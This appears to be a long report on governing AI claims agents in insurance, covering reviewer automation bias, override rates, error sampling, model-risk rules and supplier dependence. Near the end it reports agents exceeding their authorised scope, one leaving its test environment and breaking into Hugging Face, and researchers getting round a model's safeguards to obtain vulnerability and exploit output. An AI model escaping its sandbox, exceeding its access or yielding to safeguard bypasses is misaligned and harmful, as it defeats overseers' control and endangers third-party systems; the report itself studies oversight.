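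The effort of disagreeing with an AI also affects whether reviewers correct its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data and were less likely to correct errors when a correction took extra effort. An insurer creates the same problem if a handler can approve a refusal with one click but must write three paragraphs to reverse it. Requiring a short reason for either choice would make them equally easy.

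If an insurer judges its reviewers by the number of files they close, they have an incentive to agree with the agent, because that is the quickest way to close a file. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that a different incentive scheme significantly reduced overreliance in an experiment with 180 people.

Explanations are a less reliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the burst pipe example, the agent might explain that it refused the claim because the plumber mentioned corrosion. The plumber did mention it, so the explanation makes the mistake more convincing unless the handler also reads the sentence about the failed joint.

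### Where people and AI do better together

Most people become more accurate with AI, even counting the errors it leads them into. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers on generative AI and found that people working with it outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But in the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers with little human checking, so some individual results may be wrong, but the overall pattern matches the same researchers' conventional analysis from 2024.

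*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in a 2024 analysis, combining a person with an AI gained 0.46 when the person was better at the task, and lost 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. A person who knows more can spot the AI's mistakes, but one who knows less mostly adds new ones.

This is a problem for rules that require a person to approve each refusal. If the agent became better than the handlers at judging leak claims, handlers who overruled it could make the results worse on average. But the experiments measured only task performance, and advocates of human decisions also care about who is accountable to the customer.

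Pairing doctors with AI has had mixed results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Breast cancer screening has gone much better. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI.

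In MASAI, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and gave them decision support. A radiologist still looked at every image. An insurer could copy this by sending ordinary refusals to one handler and doubtful ones to two, with the important sentences in the plumber's report highlighted. But if the handlers read summaries instead of the report itself, the insurer would leave out the step in which a person examines the original evidence.

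In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, performance was also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers regard this result as exploratory. For a burst pipe claim, the agent might find the clause and calculate the payment, while the handler decides from the documents whether the leak was sudden.

Staff enthusiasm is a poor guide to whether an AI system improves their work. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a system that suggested follow-up questions to staff deciding unemployment claims in Colorado. The staff rated it highly, and its questions were better than those in historical cases, a comparison that alone would have suggested the system was a success. But in a randomised trial, staff with the system did no better and worked no faster than staff without it.

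People deciding without AI also make many mistakes. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of food stamp denials are wrong. An insurer should therefore compare the results of the agent alone, the handler alone, and the handler with the agent's recommendation on the same files.

### What an override rate can show

The override rate is the share of the AI's proposals that reviewers change. Insurers can calculate it easily, and examiners may ask for it, but it mixes the quality of the AI with that of the reviewers. The table shows three possible results for 500 proposed decisions.

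| Situation | Wrong proposals | Wrong proposals reversed | Correct proposals reversed | Override rate | Wrong results left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate agent, careful reviewers | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Poor agent, inattentive reviewers | 100 | 10 | 0 | 2% | 90 |
| Accurate agent, erratic reviewers | 10 | 2 | 48 | 10% | 56 |

The first two insurers would report the same 2%. The third would look the most vigilant, but its customers would have been better off without the reviewers, because only ten results would then have been wrong.

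In the food stamps experiment, caseworkers said they followed the chatbot about 70% of the time, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in that rate between those with accurate chatbots and those with poor ones. A manager looking only at agreement could have mistaken a chatbot that was right about half the time for a perfect one.

A low reversal rate can also accompany good results. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of quiz questions correctly. People alone got slightly more than a third right, and picking the best AI on the team for each question would have got about three quarters right. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both of the AI answers they saw. People helped mostly by choosing between the AI answers, which a count of reversals would miss.

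Changes in the override rate are more useful than its level. If the supplier updates the model and proposed refusals of leak claims rise by ten percentage points, careful reviewers should start reversing a larger share of them. If the override rate stays at 2%, either the extra refusals are correct or the reviewers are missing the mistakes. The insurer can find out which by examining the refusals proposed since the update.

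Insurers can also compare reviewers if they assign cases at random. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes research that used random case assignment to study how judges override AI. If one handler reverses 8% of her randomly assigned refusals and a colleague reverses 0.5%, the difference probably comes from the handlers, because their files should be similar on average. The insurer still has to reread some of the files to learn which handler is right.

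### How to test the reviewers

An insurer can measure attention directly by planting errors, as the researchers did with the physicians. The insurer adds prepared claims with known answers to the normal queue, some with wrong proposals from the agent, and counts how many of the errors reviewers catch. The mistakes should be realistic, such as a sudden leak recorded as long-standing, rather than easy to spot, such as a refusal addressed to the wrong customer. The insurer must remove the planted claims before any letter or payment goes out. It should also plant correct proposals that look odd, to find reviewers who reverse the agent too often.

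A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch 15 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%. If they catch 75 of 100, the range narrows to about 65% to 83%.

The override rate is much more informative when the insurer also knows the catch rate. Suppose reviewers correct ten wrong refusals a day. If they catch 75% of errors, they miss about three out of 13 wrong refusals. If they catch 10%, they miss about 90 out of 100. These estimates are reliable only if the real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, so the insurer should update its test files whenever it finds a new kind of mistake.

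Blind second review can reveal errors that nobody thought to plant. A second handler decides the claim from the original documents without seeing the agent's answer or the first handler's, and a senior colleague examines any disagreement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar arrangement in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a set limit, the case went to joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it.

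Fifty blind reviews a week would take ten hours at 12 minutes each. Some should cover claims that the agent decided alone, since no person would otherwise review them. If 1% of those decisions were wrong, a weekly sample of 50 would contain an average of one error every two weeks, so the insurer would need a larger sample to measure the error rate. Two handlers can also make the same mistake, especially if both learned the same wrong reading of a policy clause.

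Minimum reading times are easier to automate but are weaker evidence of careful review. An insurer can record which documents a reviewer opened and for how long, then question any refusal approved in 40 seconds. That catches quick sign-offs like those at issue in the Cigna dispute, but not inattentive reading. In the food stamps experiment, caseworkers with and without suggestions spent a median of 37 and 38 seconds on each question, although wrong suggestions badly reduced their accuracy.

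Reviewers need practice to keep their skills over the longer term. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who began using AI routinely in colonoscopies. When they worked without it, the share of procedures in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before the change to 22.4% after. The study had no control group, so something else may have caused part of the fall. An insurer could guard against the same loss of skill by having each handler decide some claims without the agent, which would also supply the blind reviews.

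### When review works, and what insurers would have to publish

Review is most likely to work when the handler knows or can find out something the agent doesn't, and has time to use it. In the burst pipe claim, the handler can phone the plumber, but she has enough time only as long as she gets 12 minutes for the review. When volume rises, the insurer therefore has to change staffing or limit what the agent may propose before reviewers start saving time by reading less.

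The order in which the reviewer sees the documents and the agent's answer probably matters as well. If 20 wrong refusals a day reached reviewers who performed as the caseworkers did on easy questions, they would get about six right when shown the agent's answer and about 15 when shown only the documents. These numbers are only an illustration, because claims are different from quiz questions. Sánchez proposes that clinicians form their own view before they consult the AI, though he presents this as a concept that still needs testing. The pathologists recorded their own estimates first, and some still switched to a wrong answer.

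On current evidence, reviewers who must approve every refusal will catch some errors but could easily miss most of them if they see a confident recommendation and have a few minutes to check it. The share they would miss in insurance is less certain, because the best experiments used benefits questions and medical cases.

Insurers could supply the missing figures: reviewing time per case, the override rate, the share of planted errors caught and the results of blind reviews. They would need to report each figure by type of decision, both at normal volume and after a surge. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* notes that many health insurers don't document how accurate their models are, so some would have to start by measuring and recording that.

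A single insurer could also run an experiment with 200 prepared claims, each with a wrong proposal. Handlers would review 100 of them, chosen at random, with the agent's recommendation and the other 100 without it. The insurer would then repeat the test with other files when the team is three times as busy. If handlers caught 75 errors without the recommendation and 30 with it, chance could not plausibly explain the difference, and the insurer would know to hide the agent's recommendation until handlers had recorded their own decisions.

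## Whether periodic testing detects an agent's failures

Validation before launch and scheduled audits, like the experiment with 200 prepared claims, assess an agent only as it was on the day of the test. How much a later change matters depends on how long a fault can run before the next test and whether that test would find it.

### How insurers traditionally control their models

Model risk management is the routine that banks and insurers use to keep errors in their models from causing losses. Suppose an insurer has a formula that uses a house's age and location to predict the cost of water damage. The insurer lists the formula in an inventory, with its owner and permitted uses. A specialist who didn't build it validates it by checking the data and statistics and comparing its predictions with past claims. A manager or committee then approves it for home policies. A year later, a reviewer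 compares the predictions with that year's claims and decides whether the formula is still good enough.

Canada's federal supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), will soon expect insurers to follow this routine for AI as well as for ordinary formulas. Its *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers life insurers, property and casualty insurers, and the Canadian branches of foreign insurers, along with banks. The 2017 version covered only deposit-taking institutions. The law firm Blakes dates the final text to 11 September 2025, which gives insurers almost 20 months to prepare. OSFI had first proposed 12 months, and the industry asked for three years.

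E-23 defines a model broadly enough to include the language model behind the burst pipe agent. An insurer must rate each model's risk, based partly on its autonomy and its effect on customers, and the rating determines how often and how thoroughly independent reviewers examine the model. When the industry asked how often these reviews should happen, OSFI declined to set a frequency.

The guideline defines model risk as the risk of adverse financial impact, so, like the FAIR method, it is poorly suited to assessing wrong refusals. The insurer can still give the agent a high risk rating because of its effect on customers, but it has to look for harm that doesn't appear in its accounts.

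*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) argues that traditional model risk management relies on a mostly unstated assumption that a validated model gives stable results until the next review. The water damage formula meets this assumption because the same house gets the same prediction until someone edits the formula.

That criticism is a little unfair to the tradition. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) counts ongoing monitoring among its three pillars, because conditions change after a model is built and its data no longer reflect them. E-23 also requires much more than a yearly check. Insurers must monitor changes in performance, data and outside dependencies, including version updates, and a modification or a breach of a performance threshold should prompt a new review. But OSFI lets each insurer decide how quickly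 to do this. An insurer that checked its claims agent once a month could argue that it was following the guideline, even though the agent would make 300,000 claim decisions between checks.

### Errors across many steps

An agent might take ten steps to handle a complicated claim, including the usual checks, phoning a plumber and ordering an inspection. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about 9.6% of claims will have at least one error (1 − 0.99^10). A validator who tested each step separately could approve all ten and still release an agent that mishandles almost one claim in ten, so the insurer needs to test whole claims, from the first message to the payment.

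The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, calls this a useful starting assumption that nobody has confirmed as a law. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes from its own measurements that errors at different steps are positively correlated, and says this makes long tasks much less reliable. But if every step in the claims agent's work still has an error rate of exactly 1%, correlation puts more of the errors into the same claims, and fewer than 10% of claims go wrong. The total exceeds 10% only if some steps are less reliable in a real claim than they were in the validator's test. This is quite likely, because a validator tests the coverage check with correct facts, while in a real claim the check may receive a wrong date from an earlier step.

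Averages can also hide rare but severe failures. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents ran a simulated vending machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model failed badly in some runs and rarely recovered. An insurer that tested such an agent on a few dozen claims might see only good runs. Testing for long enough is also difficult. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks evaluate episodes lasting minutes, whereas a burst pipe claim can stay open for weeks while the agent waits for a builder's reply.

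The best evidence on where errors start comes from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible effect was 67% of the run. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

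The burst pipe claim follows this pattern, because the sentence about the failed joint is in the file long before the refusal letter goes out. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) explains that such results are hard to spot because later steps reuse the early mistake as if it were correct, so the output can be consistent but wrong.

Wang and colleagues used an AI model, Claude, to annotate the runs, and most of the tasks involved answering research questions, so the percentages may not apply to insurance. They also studied only failures, so the percentages don't measure how often agents fail.

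In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, the model supplier's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. This finding came from a simple text search, so it doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. A claims system could fail in the same way if a customer's description of a violent injury triggered a filter and the software returned a default refusal. Validators would discover this only if their test claims included such a description.

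A test with no errors also sets only a loose upper limit on the agent's error rate. If the agent gets all 200 prepared claims right, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%, or 150 wrong decisions a day. Validation before launch can rule out an agent that is wrong 5% of the time, but showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 prepared claims without an error.

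### Changes that nobody approves

Validators test one version of the agent, but several people outside the validation team can change what it does.

| Change | Example for the burst pipe agent | What might start a new approval |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the language model | The agent begins to treat corrosion as proof of a slow leak | A notice from the supplier, if the contract requires one |
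| Staff edit the instructions | A manager tells the agent to avoid "unnecessary" questions to customers | A rule that instructions count as part of the model |
| The agent gets a new tool | It can now look up earlier claims at the same address | An access request, if the IT department tells the risk function |
| The incoming data change | Plumbers switch to a new report form | Nothing, unless monitoring picks it up |

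*Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that the first two changes can happen outside a firm's change-control process. The inventory would still list the agent as validated, but that entry would be out of date.

OSFI's *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin from July, warns that updates to instructions, models, data, tools or outside services can unintentionally change an AI system's behaviour. It suggests that firms treat all of these as controlled technology, monitor what agents do and test them under stress. The bulletin is weaker than E-23 because it says only that firms "can consider" these measures.

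Firms asked OSFI to let them validate a supplier's update after it had gone live, since they often can't control the timing. OSFI refused to add a grace period to E-23, though a firm's policy may allow limited and specific uses before validation is complete. OSFI also made no exception for suppliers that won't share documentation. For models that keep learning while in use, however, each firm decides when a change is large enough to need approval, and a claims department that wants to move quickly has a reason to set that threshold high.

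American bank regulators, by contrast, left generative and agentic AI out of their new guidance on models because the technology is "novel and rapidly evolving". *Model Risk Management* (2026), an April bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced that the OCC and two other agencies had replaced their 2011 guidance. The new guidance is for banks, so it wouldn't have bound insurers anyway. Banks must still manage these systems under their general risk rules, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains. But the guidance gives auditors no accepted method for testing an agent, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) finds no shared framework for validating agents anywhere in the financial industry.

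*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) proposes requiring firms to reauthorise an agent whenever its underlying model, its workflow or an outside connection that controls its actions changes, instead of on a fixed schedule. This would have caught the supplier's Monday update if the insurer had known about it, but not the plumbers' new form, because no one at the insurer or the supplier changed anything. To catch problems like that, the insurer has to monitor the agent's decisions.

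### How long a fault runs before someone notices

Suppose a change raises the error rate of the hypothetical insurer's agent from 1% to 3%. At 10,000 decisions a day, the agent now makes 300 wrong decisions a day instead of 100. If the change takes effect just after a quarterly review, the agent makes 18,000 extra wrong decisions in the 90 days before the next one. A change at a random point in the quarter would run for 45 days on average before the next review and produce 9,000 extra wrong decisions.

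Those figures assume that the review finds the fault. Reviewers who read 100 files can expect about one error in normal times and three after the change. If they raise the alarm at four or more errors, which the normal error rate would rarely produce, they have only about a 35% chance of noticing the change. If they miss it, the fault runs for another quarter.

The alternative is to check a random sample every day and plot the error rate on a control chart, a graph with a limit that ordinary variation seldom exceeds. The usual limit is three standard errors above the normal rate. For a normal rate of 1% and a sample of 500, one standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 500), or about 0.45 percentage points, so the limit is about 2.3%, and 12 wrong decisions in the sample exceed it. After the change, the sample contains 15 wrong decisions on average, and the chart has about an 82% chance of signalling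 on the first day and a 97% chance of doing so by the end of the second.

Reading 500 files at 12 minutes each takes 100 hours a day, as much time as reviewing all the claims the insurer escalates. Smaller samples take longer to reveal a failure but require much less reviewing time.

| Files checked each day | Errors that trigger a signal | Chance of a signal on the first day | Average extra wrong decisions before a signal | Average time between false alarms | Reviewing time a day |
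|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12 | 82% | 240 | 190 days | 100 hours |
| 100 | 4 | 35% | 570 | 54 days | 20 hours |
| 50 | 3 | 19% | 1,060 | 72 days | 10 hours |

Even the smallest sample finds the fault after five or six days on average. Reading 50 files a day adds up to 4,500 in a quarter. If the insurer saved all 4,500 for one review at the end of the quarter, it would almost certainly notice the fault, but as many as 18,000 extra wrong decisions would already have gone out. Checking 50 files a day takes the same number of hours and protects far more customers.

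A fault that affects only one type of claim can go undetected for weeks, even with a large sample. The misreading of corrosion causes 20 wrong refusals a day, which raises the overall error rate from 1% to 1.2%. A daily sample of 500 claims would take about seven weeks on average to signal, by which time the agent would have wrongly refused around 1,000 customers. But if 1% of the 200 daily leak claims are normally decided wrongly, those 20 refusals raise the error rate among leak claims to 11%. A sample of 50 leak claims, a tenth of the size, would then have a 92% chance of signalling on the first day.

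The insurer doesn't know in advance that leaks will be the problem, so it would need a chart for each type of claim, and more charts produce more false alarms. With 20 charts of 50 files each, it could expect a false alarm about every four days, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. It could instead suspend the agent's power to refuse a type of claim only after signals on two days in a row, which would happen falsely once or twice a year. However, the agent would wrongly refuse 20 more customers during the extra day. Twenty charts also require 1,000 files a day, so the insurer would probably keep separate charts for refusals and a few high-risk claim types and sample the rest together.

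### Someone must know the right answer

All these calculations assume that someone knows the right answer for each sampled claim. To mark a refusal as right or wrong, a handler has to read the original documents and perhaps phone the plumber. If she sees the agent's recommendation first, she is likely to miss some of its errors. If handlers recognised only half of the wrong decisions, a rise in the true error rate from 1% to 3% would be measured as a rise from 0.5% to 1.5%. Even with the limit lowered to match, a sample of 500 would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting the rise on the first day.

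Sometimes the correct answer isn't yet known when a decision is tested. Valuation errors, for example, can't be charted until the final repair bills arrive, so the chart might be three months behind regardless of sample size.

Prepared claims partly avoid the difficulty, because an expert works out each answer once and the insurer can reuse it every night. Suppose the test set includes 20 leak claims that the old version of the agent decided correctly, and the new version gets 10% of such claims wrong. There is an 88% chance that the new version gets at least one of the 20 wrong on the first night. The test needs no customer files and very little staff time, but it can only reveal mistakes that the test set covers. The agent's answers also vary from run to run, so a single failure is a reason to investigate rather than to shut the agent down immediately.

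Other figures, such as the refusal rate that triggers automatic suspension, can be calculated without knowing the right answers. They respond quickly, but a rise in refusals after a storm may be correct.

### Documented failures

Few failures of insurers' AI agents are public, so the best-documented cases concern simpler software. The largest of these come from Australia. In October 2021 ASIC called on general insurers to check whether customers had received the discounts they were promised. ASIC's *When the price is not right* (2023) reports that 11 insurers with 68% of the market found they had overcharged more than 5.6 million customers by an estimated A$815 million.

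Almost half of that sum came from price floors, which stop a premium from falling below a set amount. ASIC illustrates the error with a A$100 premium, a 10% discount and a A$95 floor. If the program applies the discount first, the price falls to A$90 and the floor raises it to A$95. If it applies the floor first, the customer pays A$90, as promised. Six of the 11 insurers found that price floors had reduced promised discounts.

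ASIC had reported in February 2015 that minimum premiums could undermine no-claims discounts, and it reminded insurers of the pricing risks in 2017. The reviews that measured the problem came more than six years after the 2015 report. The insurers found the errors themselves, but only after the regulator told them to look for them.

These programs were not agents, and they gave the same result every time. A validator who compared a few dozen premiums with the advertised discounts could have caught the wrong order before launch. The case shows how poorly some insurers tested their systems, but it doesn't prove that periodic testing can't work. It does suggest that an insurer can't test much, however often it tests, unless it records what it promised and why it changed prices. In one insurer's data, about 12.5 million of 13.5 million manual price changes had no recorded reason.

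Three smaller failures were discovered in different ways. One insurer found while reviewing call-centre recordings that it had not applied some multi-policy discounts from the start of the policies, which cost customers an estimated A$3.4 million. Another insurer's system sometimes gave drivers the wrong no-claims discount if the decision on fault changed shortly before renewal. Staff corrected the discount by hand after a customer asked about it, so drivers who didn't ask kept paying the wrong price. Westpac's insurance business sold more than 7,000 customers duplicate policies for the same property, and a court found that the business lacked adequate procedures to detect or prevent this. ASIC doesn't state in its account of these cases how long the errors had lasted.

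Customers' complaints are a poor substitute for testing. ASIC notes that customers often can't tell whether a price is right, and some insurers failed to give even their own staff the full discount. A later review by ASIC covered 11 insurers that had received more than 1.4 million complaints. The insurers identified only 85 systemic issues, and nearly half of the insurers identified none. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority, an independent body that settles disputes, found 11 systemic issues in about 16,000 complaints. Disputes that reach the authority are probably more serious than the average complaint, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the insurers should have learned more from 1.4 million complaints.

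Outside Australia, journalists revealed Cigna's disputed batch refusals after the system had been in use for more than a decade. Here too, the information came from outside the insurer's own checks.

Several factors probably keep AI agents' failures out of the public record. Agents that decide claims alone are still rare. Customers can't see whether an agent misread their documents, and those who complain may get their money without anyone asking what caused the error. Insurers report breaches to supervisors, who mostly publish totals. An insurer with weak monitoring, which APRA found at large Australian firms, may not know of any failures to report.

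In 2026 several agents exceeded their authorised scope while their developers were running them. One of them, an OpenAI agent, left its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, as Mondaq recounts. Such incidents make it harder to assume that an agent will take only the actions its testers thought of. They don't show that insurers' agents behave this way, because OpenAI had instructed its agent to test its hacking abilities, while a claims agent has a different task and usually far narrower access. They also don't show how often a claims agent misreads a plumber's report, which is the more likely way for it to harm a customer.

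### What can stay periodic and what must become continuous

Independent validation before launch is still worth doing because it can stop a bad agent before it reaches customers, and it measures the normal error rate, which the insurer needs to draw a control chart. Validators should test whole claims, including long and awkward ones, and compare the agent's recorded facts with the documents.

Quarterly audits come too late to protect customers from last month's update, but they are still useful for other purposes. Auditors can check that handlers actually read the daily samples, that someone investigated each signal, and that the test claims still resemble real ones. They can also look for faults present since launch, which a chart of changes won't show. For this they need complete records of what the agent read and did, because running a claim again doesn't reliably reproduce the original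 decision.

The insurer has to reapprove an agent whenever it changes, instead of on a fixed schedule. It should rerun the prepared claims before any new model version, instruction or tool goes live, and record in the inventory the exact combination that passed. If a supplier won't announce its updates, the insurer has to rely on the nightly test to notice them.

Insurers have to sample live decisions continuously and check refusals separately. This sampling will meet more resistance than the other parts of testing, because it permanently occupies staff whom the agent was supposed to replace. For the hypothetical insurer, reviewing 50 refusals and 50 other decisions a day would take 20 hours, or between three and four handlers. A smaller insurer with 200 decisions a day can't detect failures quickly by sampling, since even at an error rate of 3% the agent makes only six mistakes a day. It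 would have to rely more on prepared claims and on letting the agent decide less. It could also have a handler read every proposed refusal, which would mean ten files a day if the agent refuses 5% of claims.

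## Whether insurers can stop or replace a supplier's AI

Finding a fault through a daily sample protects customers only if the insurer can then stop the agent and still decide claims. Stopping the agent is easier than deciding claims without it. An insurer that rents its agent depends on several other companies to keep it running, and any of them can change or withdraw part of it.

### Who can see, change or stop the model

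Suppose the hypothetical insurer buys its claims agent from a software vendor. The vendor wrote the agent's instructions and connected it to the insurer's records, but rents the language model from a developer, which runs it on a cloud provider's computers.

| Company | What it can usually see | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Claim files, decisions and the logs the vendor supplies | Payment limits, escalation rules and the agent's access | The agent's access to its records and payments |
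| Software vendor | The agent's instructions and actions | The instructions, the tools and the choice of model | The agent, for one insurer or for all |
| Model developer | How it trained the model, and some or all of the requests | The model and its safety filters | The model, for every vendor that rents it |
| Cloud provider | How much computing the model uses | The hardware and network | The computers that run the model |

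Of the companies involved, the insurer knows the least about the model, but it can stop wrong refusals within minutes by removing the agent's login. It can't restart a model that the developer has withdrawn, and it may have no contract with the developer.

Even stopping the AI is harder when it is part of a larger product. APRA found that suppliers increasingly embed AI in software, platforms and developer tools. If the vendor's system also stores the claim files and prints the letters, the insurer needs a way to turn off the AI agent without shutting down the rest of the system.

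Some developers publish their models so that anyone can run a copy. An insurer that runs one on its own computers can keep using it even if the developer withdraws the model. But the insurer has to maintain and secure the copy itself, which takes specialists that a small insurer may not have.

### Dependence on one supplier

APRA found that some large Australian financial firms depended heavily on a single provider for several uses of AI. Few had shown robust contingency plans or tested how they would leave or replace a critical AI provider. If the hypothetical insurer used one model for claims, fraud checks and its customer chatbot, an outage would delay payments and disable the chatbot customers would use to ask about the delay.

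A backup from another vendor doesn't help if both vendors use the same model. APRA found that firms often can't see which models and subcontractors their suppliers rely on, so an insurer may not know that its vendors share a model. APRA expects firms to map the whole AI supply chain and to have a credible fallback wherever AI supports a critical operation.

Besides the missing terms on model updates, APRA saw limited evidence that contracts covered audit rights, notice of incidents and changes in how suppliers handle data. Without a duty to report incidents, a vendor could discover on Monday that its agent was misreading plumbers' reports and not tell the insurer until Friday, after 100 claims had been wrongly refused.

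An insurer has good reasons to use one supplier. It negotiates one contract and tests one model, whereas a second model would have to pass the same tests after every change to the agent's instructions. But an insurer that has never tried its exit plan can't know whether it would work, and on APRA's evidence few large firms had tried theirs.

### CPS 230 and its 2026 amendments

Under APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026), an insurer must set three limits for a critical operation such as claims processing: the longest disruption it would tolerate, the most data it would accept losing, and the minimum service it would maintain during the disruption. The hypothetical insurer might promise to decide every urgent claim within two days, even with the agent switched off. The board must approve the limits, and an insurer that exceeds one must notify APRA within 24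 hours.

The standard covers any "material" service provider, meaning one that an insurer relies on for a critical operation or that exposes it to material operational risk. It doesn't mention AI suppliers. Providers of claims management and core technology count as material unless the insurer can justify leaving them out, so the vendor of an AI claims agent almost certainly counts. A model developer counts if the insurer rents the model directly and relies on it to decide claims. If the vendor rents the model, the developer is a "fourth party", and APRA's *Prudential Practice Guide CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026) recommends that insurers take reasonable steps to list such companies. A developer whose model only edits staff emails probably isn't a material provider.

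The contract with a material provider must cover service levels, audit access, liability and termination, and require the provider to disclose important subcontractors. The insurer must also be able to leave the contract in an orderly way. APRA's *Operational risk management* (2026) applied these requirements to existing contracts from their next renewal or 1 July 2026, whichever came first. APRA examined firms in late 2025, so some of the weak contracts it saw may not yet have been subject to them.

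Amendments that took effect on the same date exempt certain suppliers from some of the contract requirements if the insurer can't negotiate terms. These include central banks, government agencies and payment systems. APRA's *Final targeted amendments to CPS 230 Operational Risk Management* records that some firms wanted to add IT and cloud providers, because large international companies resist special terms. APRA did not add them, so an AI developer that offers everyone the same contract gets no automatic exemption, although an insurer can apply for one.

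APRA sees evidence that large firms win better terms first, which then spread to the rest of the industry. This may happen with vendors that sell mainly to insurers. A model developer with customers worldwide has less reason to rewrite its contract for an Australian home insurer.

Insurers must hold a continuity exercise every year, and their testing programme must include disruptions at material suppliers. APRA's guidance gives three years as an example of the time it might take to test every critical operation. An insurer on that cycle might test the loss of its AI agent for claims only once every three years. In that time, the model and vendor could change, and most of the staff who used to handle claims could leave.

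### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

The hypothetical insurer pays claims in euros. If it is based in the EU, it must follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, with exceptions for very small insurers.

| Subject | CPS 230 | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Critical services | Claims processing, unless the insurer can justify leaving it out | Functions whose disruption would materially harm the insurer's finances, services or legal compliance |
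| Contracts | Service levels, audit access, liability and termination rights | Similar terms, plus a transition period during which the supplier continues the service |
| Exit | The insurer must be able to leave in an orderly way | Documented and sufficiently tested exit plans for critical functions |
| Testing | A yearly exercise, with severe but plausible scenarios | Continuity tests at least once a year and after major changes to critical systems |
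| AI model supplier | Covered as material if the insurer relies on it for a critical operation | Very probably covered as a supplier of digital services, with stricter rules for critical functions |

DORA is more demanding about leaving a supplier, because it explicitly requires insurers to test their exit plans. If a vendor stops selling its claims agent, the transition period also lets the insurer insist that the vendor keep the agent running while staff move to another one. But the insurer's contract is with the vendor, so the vendor needs a matching promise from the model developer.

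EU authorities can also directly oversee suppliers they consider critical to the financial system. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. It didn't include OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models many vendors rent. Insurers can still get those models through a cloud company on the list, but overseeing the cloud company doesn't give a supervisor control over the model.

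### The NAIC's work on outside data and models

American state regulators license insurers but have little direct authority over most companies that sell AI to insurers. In 2024 the NAIC set up a task force to consider how states should oversee suppliers of data and models. At the end of 2025, regulators were still discussing a draft framework that would have these suppliers register with state insurance departments.

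Registration would mainly help regulators find out how a supplier's model works and whether it treats customers fairly. It would do less to protect insurers from losing a model, since a registered developer could still withdraw it. American insurers therefore depend largely on the contract terms that the Model Bulletin encourages, which deal more with audits and cooperation with regulators than with how an insurer would leave a supplier.

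### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government can also cut off a model even if no one in the supply chain wants it to. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from accessing either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

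The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says less capable models could do the same, though this claim is based on its own tests. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the suspension. Access began to return the next day.

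Business users had almost no warning. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order* describes a programmer whose requests worked until the model suddenly returned an error. Vercel, which passes requests from its customers to AI models, told customers it didn't know if or when access would return. Routing requests through other software to get around the order was also risky. *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5 Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that compliance could extend to internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to a restricted model.

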